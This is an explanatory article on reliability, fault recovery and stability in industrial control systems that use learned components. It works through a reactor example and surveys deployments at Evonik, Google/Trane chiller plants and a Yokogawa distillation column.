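# Reliability, fault recovery and stability in learning-enabled industrial control

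## What a controller does and where learning enters it

An industrial controller is a device or program that holds a physical quantity, such as temperature, pressure, speed or flow, close to a chosen value while conditions around it change. Most controllers in service follow a short fixed rule that an engineer chose and tuned. Some now contain a part learned from data: a model of the process, an estimate that stands in for a missing sensor, or the control rule itself. Engineers call this learning-based control. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) counts 182 papers in the sessions on the subject at one large control conference since 2016. The people responsible for any controller must ensure that it keeps to its specification as the equipment ages and its surroundings shift. This is harder when the learned part is a neural network, because nobody can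 read one the way they can read a one-line formula.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a chemical reaction gives off heat in a stirred tank, and the product is good only if the tank stays near 180 °C. A thermometer measures the temperature. The 180 °C target is the setpoint, and the difference between the setpoint and the measurement is the error. The controller uses the error to calculate how far to open a valve on the cooling line. The valve is the actuator, the part through which the controller acts on the process. More coolant lowers the temperature, the thermometer registers the drop, and the controller calculates again, perhaps once a second. This is a closed loop because each action affects the next measurement. A disturbance is any influence on the temperature that the controller does not command, such as a hot afternoon that warms the cooling water. The process, its sensors and its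 actuators together make up the plant.

A one-line model, with illustrative numbers, shows why the loop matters:

x(k+1) = 1.1·x(k) + b·u(k) + w(k)

Here x(k) is the tank's deviation from its setpoint at step k, in degrees, u(k) is the controller's action, b is the temperature change in degrees per unit of action, and w(k) is the disturbance. The factor 1.1 represents a reaction that speeds up as it warms. With no action and no disturbance, a deviation of 1 degree grows to 1.1 degrees after one step, 1.21 after two and 2.14 after eight. A tank that is too cold likewise gets colder as the reaction slows, so the plant needs its controller all the time.

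Schoellig and colleagues write the general case in much the same way, and add a second equation for the measurement, which has its own noise. The controller acts on a sensor reading, which can be wrong even when nothing is wrong with the tank.

### PID, predictive control and reinforcement learning

The commonest rule is PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative. With e as the number of degrees by which the tank is too hot, the controller adjusts the valve from its normal position by

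Kp·e + Ki·(sum of past e) + Kd·(latest change in e)

The proportional term reacts to the present error. Suppose it opens the valve 5% further for each degree. If a hot afternoon calls for 10% more opening, this term alone can supply it only while the tank stays two degrees too hot. The integral term removes this remaining error, because the sum of past errors keeps growing, and the valve keeps opening, for as long as the tank is too hot. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error changes and damps the swing. An engineer tunes the rule's only three numbers, Kp, Ki and Kd. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, report that PID dominates the basic loops of process plants, and that good tuning is hard to find where the process is complex or varies with time.

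Model predictive control (MPC) replaces the formula with a repeated calculation. At each step, the controller uses a model of the plant to predict how a sequence of, say, twenty valve movements would change the temperature. It searches the sequences that stay within the limits on temperature and valve travel for the one that minimizes an objective, such as the sum of temperature errors and coolant used. It applies only the first movement, then takes a new measurement and plans again. Replanning provides feedback because each new measurement corrects for the model's errors in the previous step. The drawbacks are computing time and dependence on the model.

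Reinforcement learning (RL) finds the rule by trial and error. A designer writes a reward, a number that is high when the tank is near its setpoint and low when it is far away. A training program tries actions, records what followed, and shifts the rule towards actions that led to more reward over the long run. Bloor and colleagues illustrate this with a toy reactor whose state is one cell in a grid of temperature and concentration levels. At medium temperature, the "high coolant" action moves the reactor to low temperature nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The program has to learn from many such samples which action brings the most reward over the long run in each cell.

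Some of the trials will go badly. In a pole-balancing exercise by Schoellig and colleagues, the training program occasionally took a random action, and performance during training was erratic and could worsen for a while before improving. Such behavior is tolerable in a simulator but seldom in a chemical plant. The finished rule, called a policy, is often a neural network and comes with no proof of how it will behave in closed loop. Schoellig and colleagues' comparison of methods lists the closed-loop guarantees of model-free RL, which trains without building a model of the plant, as "none intrinsic". Bloor and colleagues similarly note that, in process plants, the standard RL formulation does not by itself ensure stability or setpoint tracking without a lasting offset. The integral term of a well-tuned PID loop routinely removes such an offset.

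### The layers of a plant

A plant has many control loops, arranged in layers. The bottom layer consists of field devices such as thermometers, flow meters, valves, pumps and motors. The basic control loops, mostly PID, sit above them, and each holds one quantity at its setpoint. In a process plant, these loops run in the distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers with shared operator screens. The supervisory layer above determines the setpoints. It may contain an MPC that coordinates a dozen loops, or an optimiser that moves the reactor from 180 to 176 °C because the price of electricity has changed.

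A separate safety instrumented system shuts the plant down when a quantity crosses a limit. It usually has its own sensors, logic and valves, so a fault in the DCS should not affect it. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's handbook on computers that act on physical equipment, treats it as a separate kind of system and lists interference with safety systems among the incidents that could endanger lives.

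Learned components appear at several levels of a control system. Near the bottom is the soft sensor, a model that uses easily measured quantities to estimate one that is too slow or costly to measure directly, such as product purity. A laboratory may analyse only one sample per eight-hour shift or per day, and the soft sensor provides estimates between samples. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, describe how engineers check the estimates offline, then online, and finally use the soft sensor as the measuring device in a control loop. They consider soft sensing the area where machine learning has gone furthest into industrial practice, although only 13 of the 534 publications they counted reported actual industrial use. Companies may well install systems that they don't publish about. At higher levels, an RL policy can retune the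 gains of a PID loop or send setpoints to an MPC that enforces the limits.

### Three different things called learning

Sometimes the data shape only a model that a conventional controller uses. Examples are an MPC with a neural network as its prediction model and a PID loop that takes its measurement from a soft sensor. The usual methods can still be used to analyze the controller's logic. Schoellig and colleagues treat the model's error as part of the disturbance w, which works well if the error can be bounded.

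In other designs, engineers train the control rule itself offline, in a simulator or from old records, and then freeze it. These rules include RL policies and networks that imitate a slow MPC, producing nearly the same actions in a fraction of the time. A frozen rule may be opaque, but it is a fixed function, so engineers can test the same controller that will run on the plant. Its main weakness is that the training environment may differ from the plant. Lawrence and colleagues describe the trained RL policy as optimal if the two are identical, but no simulator matches a plant exactly.

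Other controllers keep changing in service because they adjust their own parameters from operating data. They belong to this group whatever algorithm they use. An MPC with a learned model, for example, joins it once the model starts to update itself. Bloor and colleagues cite a design by Zhang and Li in which RL continuously updates the model inside a predictive controller to track changes such as the decline of a catalyst.

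A controller that changes in service is the hardest kind to verify. A test gives evidence only about the parameters the controller had at the time. To cover later parameters, an engineer has to show that the updating procedure keeps the loop within its specification for any data it might receive, which means accounting for every controller the updates could produce. The data also depend on the controller, since its actions determine which temperatures the plant visits. A month of smooth running may yield almost no information about how the tank behaves when it is ten degrees too hot. The plant changes over time too, so when performance slips it can be hard to tell whether the plant or the controller is the cause. Schoellig and colleagues still list continual online learning with closed-loop guarantees among the open directions of their field. One of the difficulties they name is catastrophic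 forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

A good reason to accept the trouble is that fixed parts become outdated. Lawrence and colleagues report that soft sensors built on data from a single operating mode lose accuracy as the process shifts to another, and that fewer than a third of the soft sensors in their survey adapt.

### What changes, and when a change is a fault

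Most of what happens to a plant over its life is ordinary. In the reactor, each change shows up somewhere in the one-line model:

- Feedstock. A new supplier's raw material reacts faster or slower, which alters the factor 1.1. Raw-material prices and product demand can force such switches at short notice.
- Weather. Warmer cooling water carries away less heat for the same valve opening, so b shrinks, and w shifts with the heat lost through the walls.
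- Fouling. Deposits on the cooling surface act as insulation. The effect of the valve declines over weeks and jumps back after cleaning.
- Wear. A valve stem begins to stick, so that small commands move nothing, or a catalyst loses activity.
- Replaced parts. A new valve of a slightly different size changes b overnight.
- New operating targets. At 190 °C the reaction runs at another speed, and every number in the model needs checking.

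None of these is necessarily a fault. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, the vocabulary of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property or parameter from its acceptable, usual or standard condition. The definition goes back to a 1997 paper by Isermann and Ballé. Because the deviation must be unpermitted, a fouled cooler can be called faulty only if someone has written down how much fouling is allowed.

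A failure is the loss of a required function, and a fault may or may not lead to one. Suppose a worn cooling valve can no longer open beyond 60%. The valve is faulty from the first day, but in winter the tank never needs it more than 50% open, so the temperature holds and perhaps nobody notices. In the first hot week the tank needs 70%, the temperature climbs, and the plant has lost its cooling function. The weeks in between are the only time to detect the fault and deal with it before it causes a failure. IFAC reserves "failure" for a permanent interruption, but the broader sense is more useful for a control loop because even ten minutes without enough cooling can do damage.

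### Stability, recovery and reliability are separate requirements

Stability means the plant stays near its operating point after a small disturbance. Engineers usually want a stronger form, in which the plant also returns to that point. Fault recovery means that after a component goes wrong, the plant returns to its specified behaviour, or to a reduced but safe one, within a stated time. Reliability over time means the plant keeps meeting its specification for the months or years required, despite the ordinary changes described above. A system can have one of these properties and lack another, as three invented cases show.

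In the first plant, the thermometer drifts until it reads 3 degrees low. The PID loop remains stable and promptly returns the reading to 180 after every disturbance, but the tank is actually at 183. A stability analysis of the loop would not reveal the fault. The integral term, which normally makes the loop accurate, now holds the tank at the wrong temperature, and the plant cannot recover without a second thermometer or some other check.

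The second plant has a spare cooling valve and a monitor that switches to it within seconds when the main one jams. This has worked in every drill. However, the engineers set the controller's gain while the cooler was fouled. At that gain, a deviation of 1 degree, which would have grown to 1.1 degrees by the next step, was cancelled by a correction of 1.1 degrees. Cleaning the cooler doubles the effect of each valve movement, so the same command now removes 2.2 degrees. A tank that is 1 degree too hot becomes 1.1 degrees too cold at the next step, then 1.21 degrees too hot, and the swings keep growing. The monitor does not switch valves, because every component still works.

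In the third, a learned controller runs the loop, and a simple PID controller takes over whenever the temperature strays too far. The loop is stable under either controller, and the handover works every time. It happens once in the first month, but daily by the tenth, when the catalyst has aged and the plant has a new supplier. The plant then spends a third of its hours on the PID controller, producing less than its specified output, so it is unreliable even though each recovery succeeds.

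A plant can also have an excellent reliability record without anyone knowing whether it could recover from a fault. For example, it may run for five years without an incident because no sensor happened to drift in that time.

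## Specify the behaviour and the environments in which it must hold

The claim that a controller keeps its specified behaviour is incomplete until the specification and the environment range are written down. The specification is a checkable statement of what the controlled plant must do. The environment range is the set of plant parameters, disturbances and faults under which the plant must do it. The plant whose swings grew after someone cleaned the cooler would have passed any test done while the cooler was dirty. Whether its controller was defective depends on whether it had to work with a clean cooler, which the plant's owners never settled.

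*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) expresses the full claim as C||E ⊨ P, meaning that system C satisfies property P when it runs in environment E. A new supplier or a worn valve changes E, so a proof or test made for the old E may no longer apply.

### The reactor with its numbers filled in

The one-line reactor model, x(k+1) = 1.1·x(k) + b·u(k) + w(k), needs a few more illustrative figures. The actuator effect b is 0.5 when the cooling valve and cooler are healthy. The disturbance w is at most 1 degree per step in either direction. The valve's limited travel keeps the action u between −4 and 4, and a negative u means more cooling. The controller is a simple proportional one, u = −1.2x. The specification is |x| ≤ 3, meaning the deviation must never exceed 3 degrees.

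Putting the controller into the model gives

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + w(k), with a = 1.1 − 1.2b

In the healthy plant a is 0.5, so each step halves the deviation and then adds the disturbance.

### Stability, disturbances and invariant sets

A ball at the bottom of a bowl, the illustration in Quan (2026), in *A Paradigm Transition Bridging Control Theory and Machine Learning*, rolls back and forth after a nudge and then settles. This is asymptotic stability. In symbols, every start close enough to the operating point satisfies

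|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k)

where β grows with the starting deviation and shrinks to zero as k increases. For the reactor β is simply |a|^k·|x(0)|, which shrinks whenever a lies between −1 and 1. That holds for b between 0.083 and 1.75. Near its operating point and without disturbance, the loop would survive the loss of 83% of its actuator strength.

If someone keeps shaking the bowl, the ball never settles, but gentle shaking leaves it near the bottom. Input-to-state stability describes this case by adding a second term:

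|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + γ(largest |w| so far)

The first term fades, leaving the second, which grows with the disturbance. For the reactor, γ is the largest disturbance divided by 1 − |a|, which is 2 degrees in the healthy plant and 50 degrees after an 80% loss of actuator strength. The valve would reach the end of its travel long before 50 degrees. The undisturbed loop is still asymptotically stable after this loss, so an engineer who checked only the first definition would have passed it.

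Neither definition mentions the 3-degree limit. For that, engineers use an invariant set, a set of states that the controlled plant never leaves once it is inside. A set S is invariant if x(0) in S implies x(k) in S for every later k, here under every allowed disturbance. Schoellig and colleagues explain why checking the present state is not enough: a plant can be inside its limits now and already unable to avoid crossing them. The band |x| ≤ 3 is invariant if the worst step from its edge stays inside:

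3·|a| + 1 ≤ 3

So |a| can be at most 2/3, which means b must lie between 0.361 and 1.472. The controller's output is at most 3.6 units inside the band, so it stays below the valve's limit of 4. The loop therefore meets its specification up to a loss of just under 28%, though it remains stable up to a loss of 83%.

Suppose the valve loses 40% of its strength, so that b is 0.3 and a is 0.74. The tank is 2 degrees too hot, and a hot afternoon adds a constant disturbance of 1. The next three deviations are 2.48, 2.84 and 3.10 degrees, which break the specification. Within a few more steps the controller's command exceeds 4 units, which the valve can't supply, and the temperature climbs without stopping. Calling the system stable was correct only for small deviations in an undisturbed tank.

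The calculation also assumed a perfect thermometer. If the reading is 0.83 degrees too low, a constant disturbance of 1 drives even the healthy loop to its 3-degree limit. The written environment range for this loop therefore needs to cover at least b, w and the sensor error, and to state which of them may go wrong at the same time.

### Deadlines and signal temporal logic

Asymptotic stability does not limit how long a deviation takes to shrink. With b at 0.09, the reactor loop is asymptotically stable, but an undisturbed deviation takes 86 steps to halve. Plant requirements usually have time limits, such as "For the next 1,000 steps, stay within 3 degrees of the setpoint, and whenever the deviation exceeds 2.5 degrees, bring it back to 2.5 or less within 5 steps."

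Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for such sentences. Its basic parts are comparisons on measured quantities, such as |x| ≤ 3. Engineers join these with "and", "not" and "implies", and with two operators that carry time windows: G[a,b] for "always between a and b from now" and F[a,b] for "at some moment between a and b from now". The plant requirement becomes

G[0,1000] ( |x| ≤ 3 and ( |x| > 2.5 implies F[0,5] |x| ≤ 2.5 ) )

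A program can check this formula against any recorded or simulated run and calculate a margin. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules for calculating it. A comparison's margin is its distance from the threshold, "always" takes the smallest margin in its window, and "eventually" takes the largest. In the run with the weakened valve, the margins against the 3-degree limit were 1, 0.52, 0.16 and −0.10. The smallest is −0.10, so the run violated the limit by 0.1 degrees at its fourth reading.

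Adding the deadline narrows the range of environments in which the specification holds. At a 28% loss, a tank that starts 3 degrees too hot under a constant disturbance of 1 stays at 3, so it satisfies the limit but misses the deadline. To meet both from any start within the band, b must lie between about 0.422 and 1.411, which reduces the tolerated loss from 28% to about 16%. An engineer who adds the deadline late in a project may find that the valve needs replacing almost twice as early.

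### Hard limits and average budgets

The formula above is a hard constraint, since a single violation in a single run breaks it. RL often uses a weaker kind. In a constrained Markov decision process, the usual RL problem with a budget attached, the designer chooses a cost c for unwanted events. As Schoellig and colleagues write it, the controller must satisfy

E[ c(x(0),u(0)) + c(x(1),u(1)) + … ] ≤ d

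where E is the expected value, in effect the average over very many runs, and d is the budget.

Suppose each step above 3 degrees has a cost of 1, and the budget allows an average of one such step per batch. A controller that overshoots for one step in every batch meets this budget, and so does one that runs 999 batches perfectly but leaves the tank above the limit for 1,000 steps in the remaining batch. The long excursion would be a disaster in this reactor because, above 10 degrees and under a constant disturbance of 1, the reaction and the disturbance together add more than 2 degrees per step, while a healthy valve removes at most 2. The cost function also treats a step at 30 degrees the same as a step at 3.1. Making the cost increase with each degree above the limit would fix that, but a sufficiently rare disaster would still fit within the budget.

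Average budgets are fine for quantities that add up, such as coolant, energy or valve wear, but they are a poor way to state a temperature limit.

Soft constraints, common in MPC, let the optimiser exceed a limit but add a penalty for the excess to the objective. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems, a large enough linear penalty gives the same plan as a hard limit whenever some plan can respect the limit. The controller then exceeds the limit only when it has no alternative. This is sensible, but the specification should still count the excess as a violation.

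### Robustness as the deviations a controller tolerates

An engineer can also use the calculation of b to judge a controller, by fixing the specification and finding how far the environment can deviate before the controller violates it. *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems* (Zhang, Garlan and Kang, 2020) defines robustness this way for software, as the largest set of environmental deviations under which a system still guarantees a stated property. Control engineers more often call a system robust if a small change at the input causes only a small change at the output, which works for continuous quantities such as temperature but is little use for discrete inputs such as keystrokes.

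Meira-Góes and colleagues applied the definition to models of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused several fatal overdoses, and its predecessor, the Therac-20. They required that the X-ray beam fire only when a component called the flattener is in place. Both machines satisfy this property if the nurse chooses a mode, presses enter, waits for the "beam ready" message and fires, so ordinary verification finds no difference between them. Their tool then computed which departures from this routine each machine tolerates, and the Therac-20 tolerated strictly more. For example, only the Therac-20 tolerated a nurse selecting the electron beam, pressing the up arrow and changing to X-ray. The Therac-25 could then fire before the turntable had moved the flattener into place, whereas hardware interlocks on the Therac-20 prevented this. In the model, blocking the keyboard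 until the turntable had finished moving made the two machines equally robust.

For continuous plants, a single number can sometimes describe the set of environments. In *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024) use the maximum disturbance size for which a system meets its temporal requirements under every disturbance up to that size. They apply this measure to the temperature regulation of buildings, among other cases. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) expresses the same requirement in terms of sets, where every state sequence that an allowed disturbance can produce must belong to the set of acceptable sequences. Das and colleagues extend the measure to continuous time and compute a lower bound on it, so the actual maximum is at least as large as the computed value.

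For the reactor's 3-degree limit, the largest tolerable disturbance is 1.5 in the healthy plant, 1 at a 28% loss of valve strength, and 0.78 at a 40% loss. The environment range is therefore a region in b and w, and a range for b is of little use without one for w.

Two controllers may also tolerate different deviations. If the tank starts within 2 degrees, the original controller holds the 3-degree limit for b from 0.361 to 1.472, while a stronger controller, u = −2x, holds it for b from 0.3 to 1.05. Meira-Góes and colleagues count one controller as at least as robust as another only if its tolerated set covers the other's, so their rule can't rank these two. The stronger controller suits a plant whose valves wear badly, and the gentler one suits a plant where cleaning the cooler might raise b to 1.4.

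A neural network offers no such formula. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, instead searched for the smallest change in a simulated plant that makes a controller break an STL requirement. An outer search proposes changed parameters, and an inner search looks for the worst run under them. Each search used 100 samples at each level, or about 10,000 simulations, and the researchers ran it three times per system. They also tried existing single-level search tools with the same budget. The smallest violating changes found by any of the methods were these:

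| Simulated system | What the researchers varied | Smallest violating change |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | wind, turbulence, gravity | 0.020 |
| Car on a circle | driving force, speed and steering response | 0.068 |
| Adaptive cruise control | vehicle mass, acceleration limits of the car ahead | 0.110 |
| Car on a straight track | speed and steering response | 0.156 |
| Pole on a cart | masses, pole length, push force | 0.256 |
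| Water tank | inflow and outflow rates | 0.296 |

The changes are normalised distances from the nominal parameters, so 0.296 doesn't mean a 30% change in flow, and comparisons between rows are approximate at best. The water tank, the only process plant in the set, had to keep its level error below a threshold, and it withstood the largest change before failing. The lander failed after a very small change in its parameters.

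A search that finds no violation is weak evidence of tolerance. The single-level tool found none for the lander, although one existed at a distance of 0.020. On the straight track, lowering the two control multipliers by 17% and 18% gave a distance of 0.190, and the worst run found there still met the requirement, but a different change at a distance of 0.156 violated it. Tolerance therefore depends on the direction of the change, and the distance to the nearest known violation describes only one direction.

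Kang argues in *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems* that developers should identify environmental deviations and work with them throughout development. For a plant, this means the requirement should list the expected changes in feedstock, weather and wear before anyone trains a controller.

### Full function, degraded function and safe shutdown

The specification should also cover what the plant does when a fault takes it outside the range for full operation. Chu and Garlan (2024), in *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation*, treat degraded operation as a temporary weakening of an STL requirement and recovery as strengthening it again. In their example, an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline must normally regain sight of a lost pipe within 5 seconds. In murky water, the limit may rise to 15 seconds. If a thruster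 fails, the required thrust may drop from 100 to 50 newtons. Their software searches for the smallest sufficient weakening while the vehicle is running.

An industrial plant should be more cautious about choosing requirements on the run, because a weakened temperature limit still has to be safe and somebody has to check that beforehand. Software can reasonably select among levels that engineers have already approved. For the reactor, suppose that halving the feed also halves the largest disturbance. The levels might then be:

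| Level | What must hold | Environment range |
|---|---|---|
| Full function | full feed, deviation at most 3 degrees, return to 2.5 within 5 steps | b from 0.422 to 1.411, disturbance at most 1 |
| Degraded function | half feed, deviation at most 3 degrees | b from 0.222 to 1.611, disturbance at most 0.5 |
| Safe shutdown | feed closed within a stated time after a limit is crossed, tank brought to a safe temperature and kept there | any b, including a dead valve |

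At half feed the same controller can handle a 55% loss of valve strength, so it can handle the 40% loss that was too much for it at full feed. In the earlier run the tank passed 3 degrees on the third step, so the feed has to be reduced before that step, which limits how long fault detection can take. Safe shutdown can't rely on the cooling valve, because a failed valve may be the reason for the shutdown.

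### How specifications go wrong

Specifications probably omit the environment more often than anything else. Software can build some controllers directly from a list of assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the system, and such a controller is correct by construction. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, point out that once an assumption fails, the controller may do anything, because its correctness covers only the assumed conditions. They also warn that engineers may choose assumptions because they make a controller possible, whether or not they are true. In their example, the specification for an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two devices may use a shared connection, wrongly assumes that nobody ever locks the connection. An earlier automatic repair dropped this assumption, along with the guarantee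 that a locked arbiter grants access to no one. Georgescu and colleagues found a milder repair that keeps all the original guarantees and assumes only that the arbiter always becomes active again eventually.

The same repair would be dangerous in the reactor. If the specification assumes only that an interrupted cooling supply eventually returns, it sets no limit on how long the interruption can last. A healthy loop under a constant disturbance of 1 rests at 2 degrees, and a single step without cooling takes it to 3.2. Assumptions therefore need time limits as much as guarantees do. If the water company cannot promise to restore the supply within the longest tolerable interruption, the plant needs a second source of cooling, and engineers can learn this from the specification before an accident.

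The last error is to use the reward in place of the requirement. Zhang and colleagues note that a requirement such as stopping a vehicle within the next 3 seconds cannot be written directly as a reward, and that a controller with the highest reward may still violate the specification. If the reward is minus the temperature deviation, summed over 1,000 steps, a controller that always stays 1 degree off scores −1,000. One that stays half a degree off for 990 steps and 20 degrees off for the other ten scores −695, so training would select it. Quan proposes making stability the primary aim of learning and optimality the secondary one, which would help, although a stable loop can still cross the limit. Designers can still train with such rewards if they test the finished controller against the written specification, including its limits and deadlines, and connect it to the tank only if it passes.

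## Decide how much authority the learned part gets

Once the specification and the environment range are written down, the engineer can decide what the learned part may do. With the least authority, it might only show suggestions on an operator's screen. With more, it can tune the gains of a conventional controller, choose that controller's setpoint, or add a limited correction to its output. With the most, it might move the valves itself. As authority rises, the plant generally depends less on the conventional controller's guarantees and more on the learned part being right.

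A good test at each level is to assume the learned part sends the worst output it can and work out what happens next. For the reactor, the result can be calculated exactly. The figures below are for the healthy plant, with b at 0.5, a disturbance of at most 1 degree per step, the rule u = −1.2x and the 3-degree limit.

### Advice to an operator

At the lowest level of authority, the learned program recommends actions and a person decides whether to carry them out. The existing loops, alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe actions) stay as they were, so the plant keeps whatever guarantees it had. A wrong recommendation does harm only if an operator follows it and the existing controls don't block it. Operators probably check recommendations less carefully as they get used to them.

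Evonik Oxeno, a business of the German chemical company Evonik, uses advisory models at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (Evonik, 2026) describes how engineers checked a physical simulation of the process against operating data, ran it for more than a million operating scenarios, and trained fast models to reproduce the results. The models give operators a recommendation within seconds, while the full simulation could take hours. One application is a distillation process that separates 1-butene from very similar hydrocarbons. Operators of such plants often keep a safety margin on product quality, which uses extra steam, and the models search for operating points that need less margin.

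Evonik reports that specific steam consumption fell by around 6% and CO₂ emissions by more than 8.8% in the first applications. The trade magazine Chemical Processing cites an October 2026 paper by Evonik's researchers, which reports that daily steam consumption has fallen by an average of 6% since the dashboard arrived in late 2024, with the product still within its specification. The two steam figures measure different things, because specific consumption normally means steam per tonne of product, whereas daily consumption also falls when the plant makes less. Both are the company's own before-and-after figures, and no outside group appears to have checked them. Evonik is working on sending the models' results to the control system automatically, which would remove the operator's review.

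In April, Evonik and the industrial AI supplier Imubit began a pilot in Singapore that gives staff information on catalyst life but sends nothing to the equipment (Evonik and Imubit, 2026). They plan to set performance baselines before judging the results, which makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison afterwards. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy argues in the magazine POWER that operators throughout the energy industry should keep final authority. His main example, the Yggdrasil oil and gas development off Norway, is due to start production in 2027, so it has no operating results yet.

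### Tuning a conventional controller's gains

Here the learned part changes only the gain K in the rule u = −Kx, and the engineer can repeat the earlier calculation for any value of K. In the healthy reactor, every gain between 0.9 and 2 keeps the tank within 3 degrees. Switching among those gains also keeps it there, because the same band is invariant under all of them. Loops with several state variables need a separate argument about switching. A gain outside the checked range can break the specification even while the loop stays stable. At K = 0.5, a constant disturbance of 1 takes the tank to about 6.7 degrees and holds it there.

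A learned tuner reduces manual tuning and can adjust the controller as the process changes. Bloor and colleagues describe work by McClement and others, who trained an RL program offline on many simulated processes so that it could quickly tune a controller for a new one. Bloor's group built the PID structure into the learned network. Published accounts of long plant runs at this level of authority are hard to find.

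### Choosing the setpoints

A learned part that chooses setpoints leaves fast control to the conventional loop. A bad setpoint does not make that loop unstable, but it can drive the plant to the wrong operating point. In the reactor, a setpoint that is r degrees off has the same effect as a thermometer that is r degrees off, so the limit is again 0.83 degrees. Something outside the learned part has to enforce that limit. An MPC underneath can do so, as in a scheduling design that Bloor and colleagues cite.

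The best-documented case is in air conditioning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live experiments by Google, DeepMind and the equipment supplier Trane on two chiller plants, which make cold water for buildings. One plant served a university campus and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes the control program read 50 measurements and chose 12 actions, mostly setpoints but also commands to switch equipment on or off.

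The program sampled 100,000 candidate actions that respected the fixed limits. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use of each and its effect on 24 further constraints, such as limits on measured temperatures. The program discarded candidates likely to violate a constraint, allowing for how much the networks disagreed. From the rest, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again penalising disagreement, and occasionally tried another to learn from it.

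This controller kept learning in service. Its networks retrained every day on all the data so far, so the controller was slightly different each morning. Luo and colleagues say they could not guarantee that future measurements would meet the constraints, which the program satisfied only if its predictions were correct. They could accept this because small violations were permissible, the building management system checked and could modify each action, and Trane's rule-based controller was available to take over.

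That controller also served as the baseline. The two controllers ran on alternate days, so they faced roughly similar weather, and the learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. These figures come from the companies that built the two controllers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two field experiments and does not call it a broad, lasting rollout.

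Luo and colleagues say the core algorithm of their buildings program is similar to the one in an earlier system that controls cooling in Google's data centres. The economics survey does not count the data-centre system as confirmed RL, on the grounds that no known public primary source rules out predictive control. An assessor probably does not need to settle this question, because the buildings program itself predicts the results of candidate actions and picks the best, much as a predictive controller does. The evidence an assessor will need depends much more on whether the predictor changes in service.

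### Adding a bounded correction

In this arrangement the conventional controller calculates its output as usual, and the learned part adds a correction v that a separate clamp limits to a fixed size:

u(k) = −1.2·x(k) + v(k), with |v(k)| ≤ d

The engineer can treat v as one more disturbance. A healthy valve turns a correction of size d into at most 0.5d degrees per step, and the worst step from the edge of the band must still end inside it:

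3·0.5 + 0.5d + 1 ≤ 3

So d can be at most 1, a quarter of the valve's largest action. The guarantee then holds whatever the learned part outputs, as long as the clamp works.

Giving the learned correction more authority uses up margin that the plant may need as a valve ages. The loop tolerates a loss of valve strength of just under 28% with no learned part, about 16% with d at 0.5, and none with d at 1.

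For this simple rule, a setpoint shift of r is equivalent to a correction of 1.2r. In practice the two levels differ because a supervisory program typically changes setpoints every few minutes, while a correction can act at every step and improve the response to fast disturbances. None of the deployments in this section uses a small clamped correction of this kind.

### Driving the actuators directly

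A learned controller that drives the valves directly gets no protection from a conventional loop. The valves' travel limits, the interlocks and the safety instrumented system are the only protection left. Suppose the reactor is at its setpoint, the disturbance is 1, and the controller wrongly commands +4, the least cooling available, four times in a row. The temperature rises to 3, 6.3, 9.9 and then 13.9 degrees above the setpoint. Full cooling can only just bring the reactor back after the third wrong command, and it can't after the fourth.

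Direct control can still be worthwhile because it can coordinate several actuators and act fast, sometimes on processes that nobody has managed to automate. One such process was a distillation column at Yokkaichi, Japan, which separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points and takes as much of its heat as possible from waste sources. Changes in the weather disturbed the column, and operators had to set two valves by hand because neither the plant's PID loops nor its advanced process control could handle these disturbances.

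Yokogawa, which made the plant's control system, and JSR, which then owned the plant, introduced a reinforcement learning controller there (Yokogawa, 2022). Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data, trained the controller on it, and checked the result against past and live operating data. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators at first typed the controller's outputs into the distributed control system by hand. The engineers connected the controller to the valves only after that, with the existing interlocks in place and a plan for malfunctions. It ran for 35 days (840 hours) in January and February 2022.

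The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for about a year in all, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the business, then formally adopted the controller. Yokogawa (2023) reports 40% less steam and no off-specification product. The 40% reduction is relative to the steam used when operators controlled the liquid level manually, so it does not show how RL compares with a better conventional controller. The figure comes from the vendor and its customer and apparently has not been independently checked.

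Yokogawa's accounts also conflict on whether the same control model stayed in use after a shutdown. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa says it did, even though the plant was modified during the shutdown, and cites this as evidence of robustness. According to the later account, a new version with higher stability started in April 2022 after the shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but until that is clear, the claim that one frozen controller kept working after the plant was modified deserves little weight.

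Plant staff told Yokogawa that they can stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation, which presumably means setting the two valves by hand again. During the first 35 days, several operators phoned to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They are now comfortable leaving it on, so they get less practice at the work they would have to take over if it were stopped.

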